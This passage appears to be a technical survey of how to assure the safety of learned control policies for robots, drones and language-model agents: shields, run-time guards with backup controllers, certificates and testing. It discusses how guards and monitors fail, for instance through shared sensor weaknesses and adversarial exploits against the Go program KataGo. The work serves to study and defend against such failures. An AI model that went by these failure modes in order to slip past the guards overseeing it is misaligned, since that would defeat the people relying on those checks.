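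For accidents, the average failure rate under realistic conditions matters more than the result against a perfect opponent, since nothing in a warehouse, for example, is trained to defeat the robot. But the Go results show that a long record of success can reveal little about untested conditions. KataGo could have won 30,000 games in a row against ordinary players, which would have supported a very low failure rate against such players, and still have had a weakness that amateurs can learn to avoid. Results against an opponent also matter more for machines that people might deliberately attack, including cars and drones.

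The rule against early passing completely stopped the first trick and hardly affected KataGo's strength, since the protected version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both looked ahead. It did nothing against the cyclic attack, which it was not designed to prevent. A run-time guard for a robot is a similar fixed rule that can reliably prevent the failures its designers wrote down.

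### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, show how to compute such a rule, which they call a shield, from a requirement written in temporal logic. The shield can sit before the policy and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the policy and replace an action only if it is unsafe. Either arrangement can be used both during and after training.

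A shield has to account for more than the next step. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. To find when braking must start, a program treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment. It marks every state that breaks the requirement, then marks each state from which the environment can force the system into a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The system is safe as long as it stays in the unmarked states.

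Suppose the warehouse robot drives toward a shelf on a floor divided into squares. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one square per step, or keep it the same, and then it moves. At a speed of 3, the hardest braking takes it forward 2 squares, then 1, then 0, so it needs 3 free squares. In general, a robot with speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free squares:

| Speed | Free squares needed |
|---|---|
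| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 |

Suppose the robot is 6 squares from the shelf and moving at a speed of 3. If it keeps its speed, it will have 3 squares left, which is just enough to stop. If it speeds up to 4, it will have 2 squares left but need 6. The shield therefore forbids only speeding up. If the robot is 4 squares away at the same speed, keeping its speed would leave it only 1 square, so the shield allows only braking.

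The program needs a description of the environment for this calculation, but the description can be much simpler than the environment. Here it contains only distance and speed, and leaves out the robot's battery, its bin and the contents of the shelves. It must include everything the real robot might do that affects the requirement. The size and structure of the policy do not matter.

Simple descriptions are harder to find for machines with many moving parts. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small environments with a limited number of states.

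### One decision cycle with a backup controller

Run-time assurance, a similar idea from control engineering, works more easily with continuous quantities such as speed. A monitor checks each command from the main controller, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the command would be unsafe. The main controller can be a learned policy, a conventional program or a person.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which the controller being guarded was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter, and the aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system, in service for less than two years, detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it out of the dive. The system needed a model of the aircraft and the ground, but not of the pilot.

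A state that breaks no rule now may still be unsafe. A robot 2 centimetres from a shelf has not hit it, but it will if it is moving fast. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that break no rule now the constraint set. The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the system can keep obeying the rule forever.

For a robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from speed v is v²/4 metres, so the safe set contains every state in which the distance to the shelf is at least v²/4. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives the rule for switching:

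- If the policy's command leads to a next state in the safe set, carry it out.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's command.

Suppose the robot makes ten decisions per second. It is 45 centimetres from the shelf and moving at 1 metre per second. One cycle then goes as follows:

1. The sensors measure the distance and speed.
2. The policy asks the robot to speed up at 2 metres per second squared.
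3. The monitor predicts the result. After a tenth of a second, the robot would be 34 centimetres from the shelf and moving at 1.2 metres per second.
4. The stopping distance at that speed is 36 centimetres, so the predicted state is outside the safe set.
5. The monitor rejects the request, and the backup controller brakes. The robot ends the cycle 36 centimetres from the shelf at 0.8 metres per second.
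6. The next cycle begins, and the policy can try again.

If the policy had output a command to keep the same speed, the robot would have been 35 centimetres away with a stopping distance of 25 centimetres, and the monitor would have allowed it.

For more complicated machines, engineers may not be able to write the safe set as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup controller taking over from the predicted state, and accept the policy's command only if the simulated run stays safe. But it has to finish the simulation within the fraction of a second available for each decision.

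### What has to be true for the guard to work

The guarantee depends on the model of the robot's motion. The rule above would let a robot approach the shelf at 1 metre per second until it was 25 centimetres away and then brake. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 50 centimetres to stop and hits the shelf at about 0.7 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues suggest the same remedy as for certificates, which is a model that allows for a range of behaviour. Here the model would cover every braking strength from 1 to 2 metres per second squared.

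The guard also needs the current state as input. The state, like the facts in a temporal-logic formula, may come from a neural network that interprets camera images, so a verified guard can still depend on an unverified network.

The backup controller has to work from every state in the safe set without exceeding what the motors and brakes can do. A warehouse robot's backup can usually stop the robot. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup needs a manoeuvre that it can continue indefinitely, such as circling. Even stopping may not satisfy a badly worded requirement. No controller can guarantee that "the robot never touches a person" if people can walk into a stationary robot, but it may be able to guarantee that "the robot never touches a person while it is moving".

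These conditions require much of the same knowledge as a proof about the policy, since engineers need a model of the machine and limits on what its surroundings can do. But they can leave the policy out of the analysis. Checking that a robot can stop within a certain distance is much easier than checking everything a large network might command.

### What the guard costs

A guard that allows for more possibilities has to slow the robot down more. Suppose the robot has 1 metre of clear floor ahead. Ignoring the delay of one control step, the highest speed from which it can stop in time depends on what the engineers assume:

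| Assumption | Highest safe speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Good brakes (2 m/s²), obstacle stands still | 2.0 |
| Weak brakes (1 m/s²), obstacle stands still | 1.4 |
| Good brakes, person approaches at 1.5 m/s | 1.0 |
| Weak brakes, person approaches at 1.5 m/s | 0.56 |

A guard that covers both wet floors and approaching people would limit the robot to little more than a quarter of the speed in the first row. The engineers can recover some of the lost speed with a sensor that measures how slippery the floor is, or one with a longer range.

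Switching back and forth can also make the robot jerk, as the policy speeds it up and the backup controller brakes again. Some guards instead use the safe command closest to the policy's command, often found with a barrier function. In the earlier cycle, such a guard could have let the robot speed up to about 1.17 metres per second, while the switching guard slowed it to 0.8.

A policy may behave worse with a guard than without one, because the guard can lead it into situations it did not meet in training. Training with the guard in place avoids this, but the policy may then depend on the guard. If the guard always brakes in time and the reward does not penalize its interventions, nothing in training teaches the policy to brake.

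A guard also does not ensure that the robot completes its task, so the engineers still have to test how often the robot succeeds. This takes far less testing than a safety claim does. Fifty-nine runs without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the robot delivers its bin at least 95% of the time.

### Combining tests with a guard

A guard eases the problem of repeated testing. Hobbs and colleagues point out that changing the main controller does not require verifying the guard again, and they see this as a way to get learned controllers certified sooner. After retraining the policy, the team could repeat the 59 delivery runs and keep the proof that the guard prevents collisions, as long as the proof's assumptions about the robot and its surroundings still hold.

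Combining testing with a guard can also make low failure rates easier to demonstrate. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous command in fewer than 1 in 100 runs, and the guard lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these commands. The whole system then has a collision in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs. Testing the whole system for that rate would take about 300,000 runs without a collision. Testing the two claims separately would take about 300 ordinary runs and 3,000 staged emergencies, all without a failure, and would support the combined claim with at least 90% confidence.

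This calculation assumes that the guard is as reliable in emergencies the policy causes as in staged ones. That may be false if the guard and the policy share a weakness. If a dark aisle hides a person from the camera, the policy may drive forward and the guard may fail to stop it for the same reason. KataGo has a similar problem, since its look-ahead relies on the same network that misjudges the ring of stones. This may be why examining millions of positions does not prevent the mistake. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want engineers to have some confidence in the main controller even when a guard is present. Giving the guard its own range sensor would remove one shared cause of failure, and the staged emergencies should include dark aisles and wet floors.

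## Where the positions disagree and what the evidence shows

Engineers can combine the five responses, but their supporters disagree about what makes verification hard, how far to trust a model, how much performance a policy loses by being checkable, and what to do about policies far too large for any verifier.

### Network size and the complexity of the environment

Manganaris and colleagues argue that the growing complexity of policies limits confidence in them. If they are right, engineers need faster network verifiers or smaller networks, but neither will help much if the environment limits confidence more than the policy's complexity does.

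Policies on real machines vary greatly in size. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) flew one policy with 2,084 parameters on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The policy for four-legged robots in *SHOES* (2026) has 47 inputs, hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and 12 outputs, which makes about 190,000 parameters. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* runs a policy with hidden layers of the same sizes on a real robot. The humanoid policy in *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has two hidden layers of 256 units, and the connections between them alone account for about 66,000 parameters. *SONIC* (2025) describes humanoid controllers with between 1.2 million and 42 million parameters.

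The table sets these beside three closed-loop benchmarks, two from VNN-COMP 2026 and one from ARCH-COMP.

| Network | Parameters | Use |
|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP, stability of a planar quadrotor | 275 | Benchmark with 6 state variables |
| VNN-COMP, safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | Benchmark with 2 to 6 state variables |
| Quadrotor policy | 2,084 | Ten real drones |
| ARCH-COMP, quadrotor | about 9,300 | Benchmark with 12 state variables |
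| Humanoid walking policy | over 66,000 | HRP-5P robot |
| Four-legged walking policy | about 190,000 | Legged robots |
| Humanoid motion policy | 1.2–42 million | Copying human movements |

The drone policy is within the size range of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, while the policy for the four-legged robot is almost 50 times larger than the largest of them. The actual gap is even wider because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, the networks in the second row also contain the certificate, the safety constraints and the model of the machine. But single-step verifiers can already perform some checks on networks with 138 million parameters, so size cannot be the only obstacle.

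*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its tool, CLIPPER, analyses the network and the machine's motion together. When its bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits either the range of a state variable or the range of a unit in the network, whichever it estimates will help more. On the ARCH-COMP tasks it never chose to split a unit. The researchers explain that most of the error in the bounds came from the model of the machine. In one task, only seven of the 500 units in a car's controller could be either on or off in the first pass.

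Two of the tasks, an aircraft and a quadrotor, have 12 state variables. CLIPPER took 15 seconds to bound the motion of the aircraft, whose controller has about 13,500 parameters. No tool in the comparison, including CLIPPER, could verify the quadrotor, although its controller is smaller. The quadrotor task lasts 50 steps and the aircraft task 20, so the length of the run may matter more than the size of the network. The environment can also be slow to analyze even without a network. In *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019), a standard reachability calculation for a quadcopter with ten state variables took 3.65 hours.

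Other results suggest that the network itself can make verification difficult. Every tool also failed on the spacecraft docking task, which has only four state variables and linear equations of motion. Its controller, with about 68,000 parameters, is the largest in the set. Linear motion adds little error to the bounds, so the network probably contributes to the difficulty, along with the wide range of starting positions and the changing speed limit.

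The network's role is clearer when the controller works from camera images. Akinwande and colleagues also studied a car that must brake before it hits a stopped obstacle. The car's motion is linear, with two state variables, distance and speed, but its controller works from generated images. Earlier researchers had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. In 1,105 of those, drag would slow the car in time even if the network never braked, so a simple physical argument was enough. The other 2,752 cells are still undecided.

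The environment and the length of the run therefore seem to limit verification more than the network does for small controllers that receive a few measured quantities, while the network seems to be the main limit for controllers that receive images. Researchers could test this by training networks with 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 parameters to copy the same controller and verifying each one on the same task, then keeping the network fixed and varying the number of state variables and steps. Copying large networks into a small one is practical for drones, since Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 policies about 55 times larger than their final one and taught the small policy to imitate them. However, the small policy is recurrent, so a verifier would also have to track its hidden state.

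### Hardware tests of formal guarantees

Supporters of certificates accept that models are wrong and allow for a range of errors. Supporters of testing reply that engineers cannot know that range until the machine runs.

Some guarantees have held up on real machines. In *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018), a small quadrotor stayed well within its computed error bound. The bound was not a strict guarantee, because it relied on a learned approximation of the worst disturbance.

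*Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) shows a guarantee holding in one case and failing in another. The researchers used a simulator to compute the sets of states that a wheeled robot could reach, and confirmed that these sets avoided the obstacles. The real robot stayed inside them apart from small deviations. In another run, with oily wheels that the simulator did not represent, the robot left the computed sets and hit an obstacle.

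Larger errors can also come from the machine itself. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) tested barrier functions on a real robot arm that had to stay on one side of a boundary. The model's errors were far larger on the arm than in simulation, and a standard barrier function let the arm cross the boundary. Estimating the disturbance and correcting for it helped, but the arm still crossed because the estimates were inaccurate. The researchers then added a bound on the estimation error that they updated during operation, whereas a fixed bound from earlier data did not adapt when the disturbance changed. The updated bound covered the errors with 90% confidence, which is useful but far from a guarantee that the arm will never cross.

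Because of these failures, it matters where the error bound comes from. The method in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) takes two limits as inputs, one on measurement noise and one on how quickly the model's error can change between states. It checks the second limit against the data, which can show that the limit is too small but not that it is large enough for unmeasured states.

*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) takes the constants for a robot arm's certificate from simulated runs. The paper justifies this by noting that the researchers fitted the simulator to the real arm, but they did not measure the remaining error on the arm. If that error exceeds the allowed amount, the arm will in theory settle within a larger distance of its target. This may be acceptable for an accuracy requirement, but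 less error is tolerable when the robot is next to a person.

Bounds can also be much too cautious. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) calculates how much model error a certificate can tolerate on a mathematical benchmark. The certificate's condition must stay below zero. If δ is the size of the model error, the published constants give this upper limit on the condition's value:

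−0.0386 + (1.87 × 1.42 + 2 × 5.94 × 1.23)δ ≈ −0.0386 + 17.3δ

The guarantee covers only errors smaller than δ ≈ 0.0022, where the limit reaches zero. But when the researchers raised δ to four times that value, the condition still held at every point they sampled. So a disturbance that exceeds its bound does not always cause a failure, although the robot with oily wheels shows that it can.

Engineers can check some assumptions while the machine runs. The value of a supermartingale certificate should not rise on average, so repeated rises are a sign that the model is wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) tests this monitoring in experiments that keep 16 pairs of controllers and certificates fixed and change the disturbances. One set of experiments adds slips whose probability peaks at 25%, 35% or 50%, depending on the condition. A robot could respond to a warning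 by stopping or handing over to a backup controller. Warning quickly is difficult because a few rises are normal under random disturbances, and a monitor needs time to tell them from a real change.

A long hardware trial could show how far to trust these guarantees. Researchers would record the disturbance at every step, report the largest as a multiple of the assumed bound, and list every violation. If disturbances stayed within the bound for months and the machine never broke its requirement, the case for certificates would be much stronger. If disturbances exceeded the bound every week, engineers would need wider bounds or an independent guard.

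### What a checkable policy costs

Manganaris and colleagues describe a well-known lesson from the history of AI, that methods which make good use of more data and computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Someone who accepts this lesson would expect divided, certified and readable controllers to perform worse than end-to-end policies, but fair comparisons are rare. In the labyrinth experiments, for example, the divided system did better, but it had information that the single policy lacked.

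The simulated electric car of Svedlund and colleagues used less energy with a learned model and a separate speed plan than with a TD3 policy. TD3 and a second model-free algorithm needed about 50,000 steps to reach similar performance. The resulting driving was much alike, the main difference being that the car with the speed plan slowed down earlier at one point on the route. Here the structured approach needed less data and performed no worse, but the task suited it because the engineers knew the route and the form of the equations.

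In another experiment, Svedlund and colleagues left a small delay out of the state when they designed controllers for a motor. They then tuned each controller to be as fast as possible while keeping the same stability margins. The table shows the time the motor took to move from 10% to 90% of the way to its new position.

| Neglected time constant | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
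| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

The motor's main time constant is 1, and a delay only a hundredth as long made the model-free controller more than 13 times slower. Filtering the signals reduced the problem considerably. Both methods produced simple linear controllers, so the result may not carry over to neural networks.

*Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the drawbacks of requiring a certificate in a simulated drone patrol. The drone had to take two measurements at each of two stations, each within its own time window, in changing wind. One controller allowed only actions from which the drone was certain to finish every measurement on time. A second considered only whether an action was safe. A third checked that the drone could finish on time if nothing disturbed it,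 and a fourth planned the whole patrol assuming no disturbances.

| Controller | Patrols completed | Runs that kept their guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to finish on time | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Safety only | 12 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Finishes on time without disturbances | 12 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Plans the whole patrol without disturbances | 8 of 12 | 0 of 8 |

The last column covers the eight runs that started from a state where a guarantee was possible. The certified controller completed as many patrols as the best alternatives, so certification did not visibly reduce performance. It did not visibly outperform the second and third controllers, but 12 successes show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is at least 78%. The certified controller's advantage was a guarantee for two thirds of the starting conditions. None of the four controllers was learned, so the experiment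 does not show how much learning would improve performance.

Training a network to be easy to verify can reduce its performance much more when the guarantee is more demanding. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way. One type of network classified 83.5% of test images correctly when training aimed at proofs for brightness changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, but only 57.2% when it aimed at changes of up to 8/255. The share of images with both a correct answer and a proof fell from 66.0% to 35.5%. Policies might lose less performance, since many have far fewer inputs than an image classifier.

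Choosing a network that is easier to verify can also reduce performance. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes training one policy to control many different humanoids. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, clearly did better than plain layered networks, as did networks that follow the structure of the robot's joints. Marzari and colleagues list only one verification method specifically for transformers. It covers single steps, and they do not consider it ready for reinforcement learning.

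Drones provide a counterexample. The policy that Eschmann and colleagues flew is about 55 times smaller than a rival adaptive policy with 114,872 parameters, and it performs more of the control task itself. The rival was too demanding for the onboard computers of all ten drones, so a small network was the practical choice even without any plan to verify it.

A convincing comparison would give several teams the same real machine and the same total budget. One team would train an end-to-end policy, another would add a guard to such a policy, and others would build divided, certified or readable controllers. The budget would have to include the time spent writing specifications, running verifiers and training. Judges would measure task success and violations separately, including under conditions that no team had trained for.

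### Robot foundation models and language-model agents

A foundation model is trained on broad data so that it can handle many tasks. It can be small; Eschmann and colleagues use the term for their 2,084-parameter drone policy. Verification is much harder for robot policies that take camera images and spoken or written instructions, and for language-model agents, which act by writing text, running programs and using other software.

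Developers have good reasons to make such policies larger. *SONIC* reports that its humanoid controller improves steadily with more computation and more varied data. The controller can also take commands from a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. Manganaris and colleagues nevertheless consider formal methods a promising way to make learned robot policies trustworthy. How far formal methods can do this for very large policies depends on the method.

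Engineers can still write equations of motion for a robot's body, however large its policy is, but they cannot list every scene the robot might see or every instruction it might receive. An agent that edits software or orders goods has no equations of motion, and its state may include every file and website it can reach.

Direct verification is therefore the weakest option. The VNN-COMP benchmark for vision transformers uses networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its developers deliberately kept shallow and narrow. The largest *SONIC* controller has more than 500 times as many parameters. Even with a faster verifier, someone would have to define which outputs to forbid. This can be done for "the arm's speed command never exceeds this limit", but not for "the agent never gives misleading advice".

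Certificates need a state and a model, so engineers cannot use them for a whole system of this kind, but they can use them for a smaller controller underneath the large one. For example, the large controller might choose where a warehouse robot should go, while a certified controller follows the path. The certificate would show that the robot stays close to the path, but not that the destination makes sense.

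Dividing the task applies more widely, because the high-level calculation needs only a success rate for each part. A software agent could have one part that finds a fault, one that writes a correction and one that tests it. The worst-case requirement is difficult to meet here, because the entry states include programs that nobody has written yet. Developers can measure an average success rate on a sample of programs, which helps them decide what to improve but does not satisfy the theorem.

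Temporal logic works well for events that a computer records exactly. Checking a rule such as "never send a payment before a person has approved it" requires only a record of payments and approvals, whatever the size of the model. Engineers can check the rule after each run or enforce it by blocking unapproved payments. The method is much less reliable when the facts need interpretation, such as whether a customer understood what they were approving.

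Testing and guarding are the easiest methods to extend to larger policies, since neither depends on the policy's size. For a software agent, restricted permissions can serve as the guard. Choosing representative tests is harder because developers of general-purpose agents often cannot predict what people will ask for.

According to Ladner and colleagues, small verified networks could also screen inputs before they reach a larger, unverified system. VNN-COMP includes a chatbot benchmark with two sentence classifiers of about 4,000 parameters each. One identifies questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other identifies medical questions. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which are treated as a point in space. The developers reword a sentence in many ways, draw a box around the resulting points, and use a verifier to check that the network classifies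 every point in the box correctly.

This proof does not cover the model that turns sentences into numbers, and a new wording can fall outside the box. A chatbot could also give a harmful answer to a correctly classified medical question.

Proving a closed-loop property of a camera-based policy with millions of parameters, and confirming it on a real robot, would show that direct verification can go much further than it has so far. To test a guard, developers could run the same large policy with and without it on thousands of varied tasks, and have people examine every harmful result. The share of harms that broke none of the guard's rules would be the most informative measurement, because better enforcement could prevent only the other harms, even if the guard were perfectly verified.
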